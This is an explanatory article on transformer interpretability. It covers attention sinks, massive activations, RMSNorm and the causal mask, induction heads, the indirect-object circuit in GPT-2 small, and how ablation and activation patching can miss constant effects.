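# Attention sinks, massive activations and the limits of circuit explanations in Transformers

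## How does attention work, and what is a circuit?

Almost all large language models now use some version of the Transformer, a neural network design introduced by *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them by an operation called attention. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained network to work out how it computes its output. Many of them use circuit analysis, in which they pick one behaviour and search for the set of parts, or circuit, that produces it. Their best-known result is the induction head, a unit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Circuit analysis has mostly left out two other phenomena, attention sinks and massive activations. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in the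 text, that receive far more attention than their content warrants. Massive activations are a few internal values, usually on those same tokens, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

### One token's path through the model

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out that arithmetic for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. These models are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right and predict the next token at each position.

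Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a Transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table. For the last token, "in", it retrieves a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Each Transformer layer then adds to the stream twice, first from an attention layer and then from a feed-forward layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 Transformer layers, so its final residual stream is the embedding plus 64 additions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it.

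Neither kind of layer works on the raw stream. Each takes a copy rescaled to a standard size, and in Llama the rescaling is RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector $h$, and $F$ is the attention or feed-forward layer. Sun and colleagues leave out a learned scale for each channel, because the next weight matrix can absorb it. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed RMSNorm as a simplification of LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean. After RMSNorm, every vector has the same length, so the vectors for different tokens differ only in direction. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged. The vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), so the large value shrinks to an ordinary size and the other three fall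 almost to zero.

This design, which rescales the copy and leaves the stream alone, is called pre-norm. The original Transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the stream itself after each addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains why the placement matters for training. At the start of training, a post-norm model has large expected gradients near its output, so it needs a warm-up with small learning steps. A pre-norm model has well-behaved gradients, and in the paper's experiments such models trained without the warm-up. But no step in a pre-norm model resets the size of the residual stream, so a very large value can persist through dozens of layers.

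The feed-forward layer treats each token separately. In Llama it has the form

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the rescaled copy. Two matrices each project $x$ into a space typically three or four times wider. One of the results passes through SiLU, a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches the identity for large positive ones. The layer then multiplies the two results number by number ($\odot$) and projects the product back down to the width of the stream.

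After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Rome" gets a high probability. The stream of "in" began with no information about the Colosseum, so that information could only have come through attention.

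### Softmax attention and the causal mask

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small, a model that circuit researchers often study, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head multiplies the rescaled vector $x_t$ of the token at position $t$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token $j$ to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

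$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j.$$

The middle expression is the softmax. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the square root of the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores moderate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this division, the variance of the dot product would grow with that number, and large scores early in training would push nearly all the weight onto one token and leave poorly scaled gradients. Llama also rotates queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them, which the formula omits.

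The sums run only over positions up to $t$. Models implement this with a causal mask, which adds zero to the scores of tokens up to position $t$ and minus infinity to the scores of later ones. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight.

The weights in each average are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot lower them all at once. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Even if no earlier token is relevant to the current one, the weights still sum to one and the head's output is still an average of value vectors. That output can be near zero only if the value vectors are small or cancel one another.

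The causal mask also makes the first position unlike every other. The token there can attend only to itself, and the softmax of a single score is always 1, so each head outputs that token's own value vector, whatever the query and key. Attention therefore adds something to the first token's residual stream, but nothing that comes from another token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph* (2025) concludes that attention never updates the first token, which is slightly too strong. At any given layer, the residual stream at the first position is the same for all texts that open with the same token. Some models always place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, and in those models the state at the first position is fixed once training ends. The first position is also the only one to which every token can attend.

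How sharply a head can concentrate on one token depends on that token's score and on how many other tokens there are. Suppose one token has a score of 8 and 999 others have a score of 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981 and $e^0$ is 1, the first token receives 2981/3980 of the attention, or about 75%. If the text grows until there are 99,999 other tokens, all with a score of 0, the first token's share falls to 2981/102,980, or about 3%. Its score would have to rise to about 12.6 to bring its share back to 75%.

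A hundred times as many competitors thus requires an increase of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, holding a fixed share requires the gap between the high scores and the rest to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that a trained Transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot raise its scores without limit, so every individual weight shrinks towards zero in a long enough text. Attention can still be very sharp at ordinary lengths if the gap is large. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which multiplies all scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the length so that the gap widens as the text grows.

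### Where a head looks and what it moves

Before the average $z_t$ enters the residual stream, a fourth matrix, $W_O$, projects it back to the stream's width. Papers often describe this step as joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as letting each head apply its own $W_O$ and adding up the results. Each head therefore makes a separate contribution to the stream, so researchers can study or remove one head without changing the rest of its layer.

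Writing out the matrices splits the head into two parts. Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score between two tokens is

$$x_t^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j,$$

and token $j$ contributes to the stream of token $t$ the vector

$$\alpha_{tj}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

The query-key part of the head, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, alone determines which tokens it attends to. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves from those tokens. In the Colosseum prompt, a head might use the first product to match the query of "in" with the key of "Colosseum", and the second to carry over the information that the landmark is in Rome.

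Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the parts separately. They imagine running the model once, saving the attention weights of every head, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, which is far simpler than the original model. (This holds for their small models without feed-forward layers, and with normalisation set aside.) The split also predicts a kind of error. For example, a head might make "mind" more likely when it attends from "in" back to "keep", and make "bay" more likely when it attends from "at" back to "keep". What it moves from "keep" does not depend on which token is attending, so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues report that they often see such errors in their one-layer models.

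A large attention weight is poor evidence that a head has moved much information. If $(W_O W_V)x_j$ is close to zero for token $j$, the head can give that token nearly all its attention and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

One can draw a model's computation as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The nodes may be whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, or finer units such as directions in the residual stream that represent concepts.

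*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of a circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The circuit consists of the head, the neuron and the connections between them.

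To find out whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers change its output and observe the effect on the model's prediction. The simplest change, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) illustrates the weakness of this method with an example from Nanda, in which a head adds about 100 to one channel of the residual stream on every input. Later layers have adapted to that value, so removing it may cause performance to collapse, even though the head's output carries no information about the text.

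Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. If the head writes 99, 100 or 101 depending on the text, mean ablation always writes 100, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) prefer it for this reason in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head that normally writes "Mary" then writes a blend of many names, so the model still has the information that a name should come next, but not which one.

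The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from Llama 3.1 8B. The average degradation was 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. This result covers only one set of heads in one model, and heads with a large constant output could behave quite differently.

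Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

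$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ the patched component, $\tilde h$ the activation put in its place, and $M$ a measure of performance, for example the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

The result of patching depends on its direction. Suppose the second prompt for the "Nobel Peace" circuit consists of random words. Replacing either the head's or the neuron's activation in the intact run with the one from the random run breaks the completion, so both components are necessary. In the other direction, only the neuron's intact activation restores "Prize" when patched into the random run. It already includes the head's contribution, while the head's output cannot produce "Prize" without the word "Peace".

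Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these finds the components that handle the two names, but it misses any component that registers, in both prompts, that the answer should be a country. The first position is an extreme case, because when both prompts open with the same token, the causal mask guarantees identical activations there and patching them changes nothing. Mean ablation also has no effect there if the model always starts with a BOS token and the average is taken separately at each position. Zero ablation would change the activations, but *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the BOS position untouched even under zero ablation, on the ground that this position does not distinguish one input from another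 and is better regarded as part of the architecture.

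## What have circuit analyses established about attention?

The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, is one of the most fully worked-out attention circuits. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Take the sequence A B C A B, in which each letter stands for an arbitrary token. At the last position, the model has to predict what follows the second B. The useful token is C, at position 3, but the residual stream there contains nothing about B at the start of the first layer. A single attention layer therefore cannot identify C as the token that came after B, so the circuit needs two heads, one after the other.

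The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. At position 3, it writes, in effect, "preceded by B". The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At position 5, it computes its query from the current token, B, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes | Match with the query "B" |
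|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "preceded by A" (it can attend only to position 1) | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | no |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | yes |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |
| 5 | B | "preceded by A" | no |

The induction head attends mostly to position 3, reads the identity of the token there and raises the logit of C. The match does not depend on which token C is, so the same weights work for any three tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training.

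Two heads compose when the output of the earlier one feeds the query, key or value of the later one. The formulas for a single head extend to this case. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let the previous-token head, with matrices $W'_V$ and $W'_O$, put all its attention on the token before. Setting normalisation aside, the residual stream after the first layer is

$$x_j = e_j + W'_O W'_V\, e_{j-1},$$

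and the induction head's score between positions $t$ and $j$ contains the term

$$e_t^{\top}\,\big(W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W'_O W'_V\big)\, e_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the matrix in brackets has mostly positive eigenvalues, it tends to map a vector to one that points in a similar direction, so the term tends to be large when the two tokens are the same. The matrix that copies C to the output has positive eigenvalues for the same reason. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that every induction head in the small models of the 2021 paper had both properties. In those models, a researcher can identify an induction head from its weights without running the model.

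This is K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the key. In Q-composition it enters through the query, and in V-composition through the value. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also builds induction heads by Q-composition. In this version, an earlier head attends from the second B to the first and copies the first B's position, 2, into the second B's residual stream. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 3. This works only in models that add positional information to the residual stream. Llama rotates its queries and keys instead, so its residual stream has no positional embedding to copy.

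Feed-forward layers make the weights much harder to interpret, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads in larger models by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). The definition does not specify where the head attends when the current token has not occurred before, even though its attention weights must still sum to one.

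### A second circuit: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Induction heads solve a task simple enough to state in one line. Wang and colleagues asked whether the same kind of analysis would work for a behaviour from ordinary language. To complete their sentences about Mary and John, a model has to find the names, detect that "John" occurs twice, and output "Mary".

Wang and colleagues used interventions on GPT-2 small to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads, 18% of the model's 144, which they sorted into seven main classes. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, the subject of the sentence. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Induction Heads* that the circuit also includes induction heads. These suit the task because the second "John" gives them an earlier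 occurrence to match.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three quantitative criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it includes all the components the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes none that it could do without. The results supported the explanation, but Wang and colleagues concluded that gaps remained. GPT-2 small reaches only about 80% accuracy on the task (79.7% in the run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*), so an account of how the model finds the right name doesn't explain what happens on the fifth of prompts it gets wrong.

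Wang and colleagues believed in 2022 that their circuit analysis was the largest end-to-end attempt to explain a natural behaviour. The circuit covers one sentence type in one small model. Later researchers have built on it, and it remains a standard test case.

### The 2022 case for induction heads in large models

In the same year, Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large Transformers. In-context learning means that a model uses earlier parts of its input to predict later ones better, with no change to its weights. They measured it as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This score rises when the model makes better use of a long text.

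"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. Three of the six apply mainly to small models, where researchers could intervene on the model or read its weights.

The most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, in-context learning fell sharply, and they attribute almost all of it in these models to induction heads. The same ablations also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers. They treat that result as only suggestive of how much induction heads contribute, because in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.

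A second line of evidence comes from changing the architecture. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because the key at C carries no information about B. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a trainable number $a$ that blends each key with the one before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ maps $a$ to a number between 0 and 1. The key at C can now carry information about B without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Induction is therefore enough to produce the improvement, although a large model may use other mechanisms as well.

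A third argument comes from the reverse-engineered weights. An induction head searches earlier text for a similar situation and predicts what followed it, so it must help more as the text grows longer and contains more such situations. Olsson and colleagues could find no other mechanism in the two-layer attention-only model that might produce this effect.

For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is mostly correlational. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of *Harry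 Potter* before and after this change. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". An induction head would make this mistake because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Models may learn at this point to compose attention heads in general, which would make induction heads only one of several mechanisms that become possible. For the large models, they also had only 15 snapshots from training, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

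The fifth line of evidence is a set of examples from a 40-layer model. One head that passes the test on random tokens also attends to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head handles lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads can match by meaning as well as by literal token, but they are few and hand-picked. The last argument is that the measurements look alike from small to large models, so the mechanism may be the same.

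Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with feed-forward layers, and medium and correlational for large models.

### How the circuit forms during training

The abrupt change in training raised the question of which parts of the circuit have to develop before it works, which could not be answered from snapshots. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this question in a two-layer attention-only model. Each training sequence showed images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then a third image from one of the two classes, which the model had to label. For a long stretch, the model guessed between the two labels and its accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy then jumped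 to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

To separate the parts, Singh and colleagues retrained the model while holding some of its computations at their ideal values from the start, a method they call clamping. When they clamped only the attention pattern of a previous-token head, the sudden jump in the learning curve remained. The curve became smooth only when they clamped more computations, and this led them to identify three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches queries with keys in the induction head, and the third copies the label to the output. Most earlier work had focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

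A toy model shows how three smooth processes can add up to a jump. Suppose training has to find three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose products match a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*} b_j^{*} c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2.$$

The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors, so if all three start small, the gradients are tiny and the loss barely changes. Once the vectors have grown a little, each speeds up the others' growth and the loss falls quickly. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at their final values, $a$ follows a smooth exponential curve.

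The subcircuits also explain why some data delay the jump. Matching took longer to learn when there were more classes of character, and copying took much longer when there were more possible labels. Neither change slowed the other subcircuit.

The trained model was highly redundant. Its strongest induction head alone solved the task with about 98% accuracy, but the model also scored about 98% without that head because the weaker induction heads compensated. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern. Singh and colleagues warn that ablating one head at a time can lead researchers to dismiss heads that perform the function being studied.

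Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) followed with a theoretical account, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, which analyses a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each. The input is a list of $N$ item-label pairs followed by a query item. If items and labels are vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ parameters, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. They prove that when training starts from zero weights and the data are distributed equally in all directions, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training.

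In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of these 19 numbers became large, and those three make up an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the query attend to the label whose item it matches, and the third sends the retrieved label to the output. When the researchers trained these three and held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

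The model always learns the three in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. At first, both attention layers return an average of everything in the list. That average includes the correct label, so the model can lower its loss a little by sending the average to the output, which it learns to do in a time proportional to $N$. The second layer then learns to find the right label. This takes a time proportional to $N^2$ because the training signal is weak when an untrained first layer gives each label only a small share of its own item. Attention to the preceding item emerges last. Overall, doubling the length of the list makes learning take about four times as long.

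The proof of these times assumes that all inputs are orthogonal and that only the three numbers can change. The model has no feed-forward layers, and it keeps each layer's output in separate channels instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. Muşat and colleagues therefore give a precise theory of the simplest case, but researchers have not yet extended it to a full language model.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

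Most people who speak of in-context learning mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task, and the model has to solve a new one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested whether this ability depends on induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

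They scored every head on repeated random tokens and applied mean ablation to the top 1% and 3%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 10 and 31 heads. For comparison they ablated equally many random heads from the same layers. One task asked whether a four-letter sequence repeats two letters, as in "X H X H", with the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar". These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing gives about 50%:

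| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Random 1% ablated | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 3% of induction heads ablated | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Random 3% ablated | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Induction pattern blocked in top 3% | 58.7 | 61.2 |

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In InternLM2-20B, this hurt performance more than ablating the heads.

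Crosbie and Shutova measured how much models improve on standard language tasks when the prompt includes ten examples rather than none. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, ablating 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of the improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. Hate speech detection in the same model was an exception to this pattern. They also note that ablating one kind of head cannot rule out that other kinds matter too.

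*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with a rival, function vector heads. Two groups found in 2023 and 2024 that some heads produce a compact vector representing the task in the prompt, such as giving a country's capital. Adding this function vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced that head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

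In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score overlapped little with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models the typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranks about as high for function vectors. Removing the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove heads that also act partly as function-vector heads.

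Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and leaving the top induction heads intact when they ablated function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

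Much of the conflict with the 2022 results comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the pattern reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads. The difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had chosen this measure explicitly and distinguished it from few-shot learning. The new experiments are more consistent with their hypothesis about loss than with the popular version, in which induction heads explain how models learn tasks from examples.

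The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to resolve. They drew their random controls from the same layers as the induction heads but did not control for function-vector scores, so some of the damage they measured may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. Blocking the induction pattern does not rule this out either, because in the letter tasks they blocked attention to labels, newlines and colons, which a head that infers the task from the examples might also need. The tasks also differ, in that the labels "Foo" and "Bar" normally appear among the examples, so copying can supply the answer.

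Minegishi and colleagues built a setting in which copying cannot help. A small two-layer attention model sees four item-label pairs and a query item that is not among them. The labels follow one of three tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to items, so the model has to infer the task and recall the query's label under it. Where the copying task has one jump, this one has three phases, each with its own circuit:

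- At first the model ignores the examples and relies on what it has memorised about the query item. With three possible tasks, its accuracy stays at 30 to 40%.
- Next the first layer attends to the labels in the examples, without regard to which items they belong to, and accuracy reaches about 75%.
- Finally the first layer joins each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer reads these pairs. Accuracy reaches 100%.

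The gain in the second phase is surprising, because labels without their items seem to carry little information about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler case of two tasks in which each label belongs to exactly one item. The query then has two candidate labels. If one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item under the current task, so the other candidate must be right. With $K$ items and four examples, the probability of this is $4/(K-1)$, which is one half for nine items. If the model guesses in the remaining cases, its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that such a circuit might help explain why large language models keep much of their few-shot performance when the labels in the examples are random.

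The final circuit in this setting reuses half of the induction circuit, the step that attaches earlier information to a later token. Yin and Steinhardt found a related pattern in real language models, where many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and no heads changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

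### How well supported are these findings?

Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in a 20-billion-parameter model, but the most complete interpretations of weights come from two-layer models. The table lists the best-supported claims first.

| Claim | Models and tasks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head and an induction head compose to continue repeated text | Small attention-only models | Very strong: weights, behaviour and ablations agree |
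| Some heads match and copy repeated tokens | Language models of many sizes, including one of 20 billion parameters | Strong for the behaviour; researchers have rarely checked the mechanism in the weights |
| A circuit of 26 heads picks out the indirect object | GPT-2 small, one sentence type | Good causal evidence, with gaps that Wang and colleagues acknowledge |
| Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy | 12 models up to 7 billion parameters, mostly the larger ones; natural-language tasks | Good causal evidence from Yin and Steinhardt, who control for overlap |
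| Induction heads produce most of the fall in loss over a long text | Small attention-only models; large models | Strong in the former; mostly correlational in the latter |
| Induction heads are essential for few-shot learning | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | Disputed: large effects, but no control for function-vector heads |
| Induction heads form from three interacting parts | Two-layer models on artificial tasks | Strong within those models; untested in full language models |

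## Where do circuit explanations stop?

A circuit claim covers one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. When Wang and colleagues call a head in GPT-2 small a name mover, they describe what it does in sentences about Mary and John. Their evidence doesn't show what the same head does in a recipe or a computer program.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far such descriptions generalize by examining individual heads of the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found that one of these heads helps track line width by attending from each newline to the previous one. On the broad sample, it also does two unrelated things. It attends from "ability" back to "interpret" when the tokenizer has split "interpretability", and from "776" back to "1" in the year 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate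 cluster for each behaviour, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the three are distinct. Their account of the years was still incomplete, because the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

Another head in the same model followed a pattern on constructed prompts that only partly explains its behavior. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But when the researchers went back to ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

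The list of heads in a circuit can be incomplete too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) selected heads in Pythia 1B, a small open language model, by two criteria. One picked out previous-token heads and the other induction heads, with no overlap between the two sets. Ablating either set reduced accuracy on repeated synthetic sequences to near zero, so a researcher who used only one criterion would have missed the other necessary set. This evidence is weak, because Pythia 1B was right on only 4.05% of the sequences before any ablation. OLMo 1B, another open model, started at 1.00%. Its accuracy rose to 2.20% when random heads were ablated and fell to zero when the previous-token heads were ablated, so the random ablation had the larger effect. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) gives better evidence. It used a new method to trace parts of the well-studied indirect-object circuit in GPT-2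 and found redundant paths and considerable detail that earlier studies had missed.

### Effects that are the same in every run

Activation patching traces only what differs between two runs, so it can miss most of what a head writes. Suppose the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", each landmark is a single token, and a head at the last position puts 90% of its attention on "The" and 10% on the landmark. The causal mask prevents "The" from attending to the landmark, so the value vector of "The" is the same in both runs.

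Suppose that the head's output matters in only two channels of the residual stream. After multiplication by $W_O$, the value of "The" is (4, 0), that of "Colosseum" is (0, 10) and that of "Louvre" is (0, −10). The head then writes (3.6, 1) in the Colosseum run and (3.6, −1) in the Louvre run. Intervening on the Colosseum run gives:

| Intervention on the head | What it writes | Change in channel 1 | Change in channel 2 |
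|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.6, 1) | – | – |
| Patch from the Louvre run | (3.6, −1) | 0 | −2 |
| Mean ablation over the two prompts | (3.6, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | −3.6 | −1 |

Patching and mean ablation both correctly show that the head carries information about the landmark. Neither changes the 3.6, which is by far the largest part of the output. If the head put all its attention on "The" in both runs, both interventions would have no effect, and the head would look irrelevant even if the model depended on its output.

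The cancellation is complete only when the attention weights also agree. Let $u_1$ be the first token's value after $W_O$, let $\alpha_1$ and $\tilde\alpha_1$ be the weights on that token in the two runs, and let $r$ and $\tilde r$ be the contributions from all other tokens. Patching changes the head's output by

$$(\tilde\alpha_1 - \alpha_1)\,u_1 + (\tilde r - r).$$

If the weight on "The" were 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the other, the first term would change channel 1 by −1.6. Patching can therefore detect that a head attends more to the first token in one prompt than in another, but not the part of that attention common to both. Zero ablation removes the shared part too, but performance may then drop only because later layers had adapted to its presence.

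The choice of reference set for mean ablation determines which signals count as constant and are therefore kept by the ablation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) used this property deliberately to study neurons in GPT-2 small that help set the model's confidence in its predictions and become more active when text repeats. The researchers replaced an induction head's output with its average over the repeated half of the text, which removed the identity of the copied token but kept any general signal of repetition. One neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. When they ablated the same head with the BOS token as the baseline, it fell to roughly 4. Most of the head's effect on this neuron therefore came from the general signal, which an ordinary reading of the mean-ablation result would have missed.

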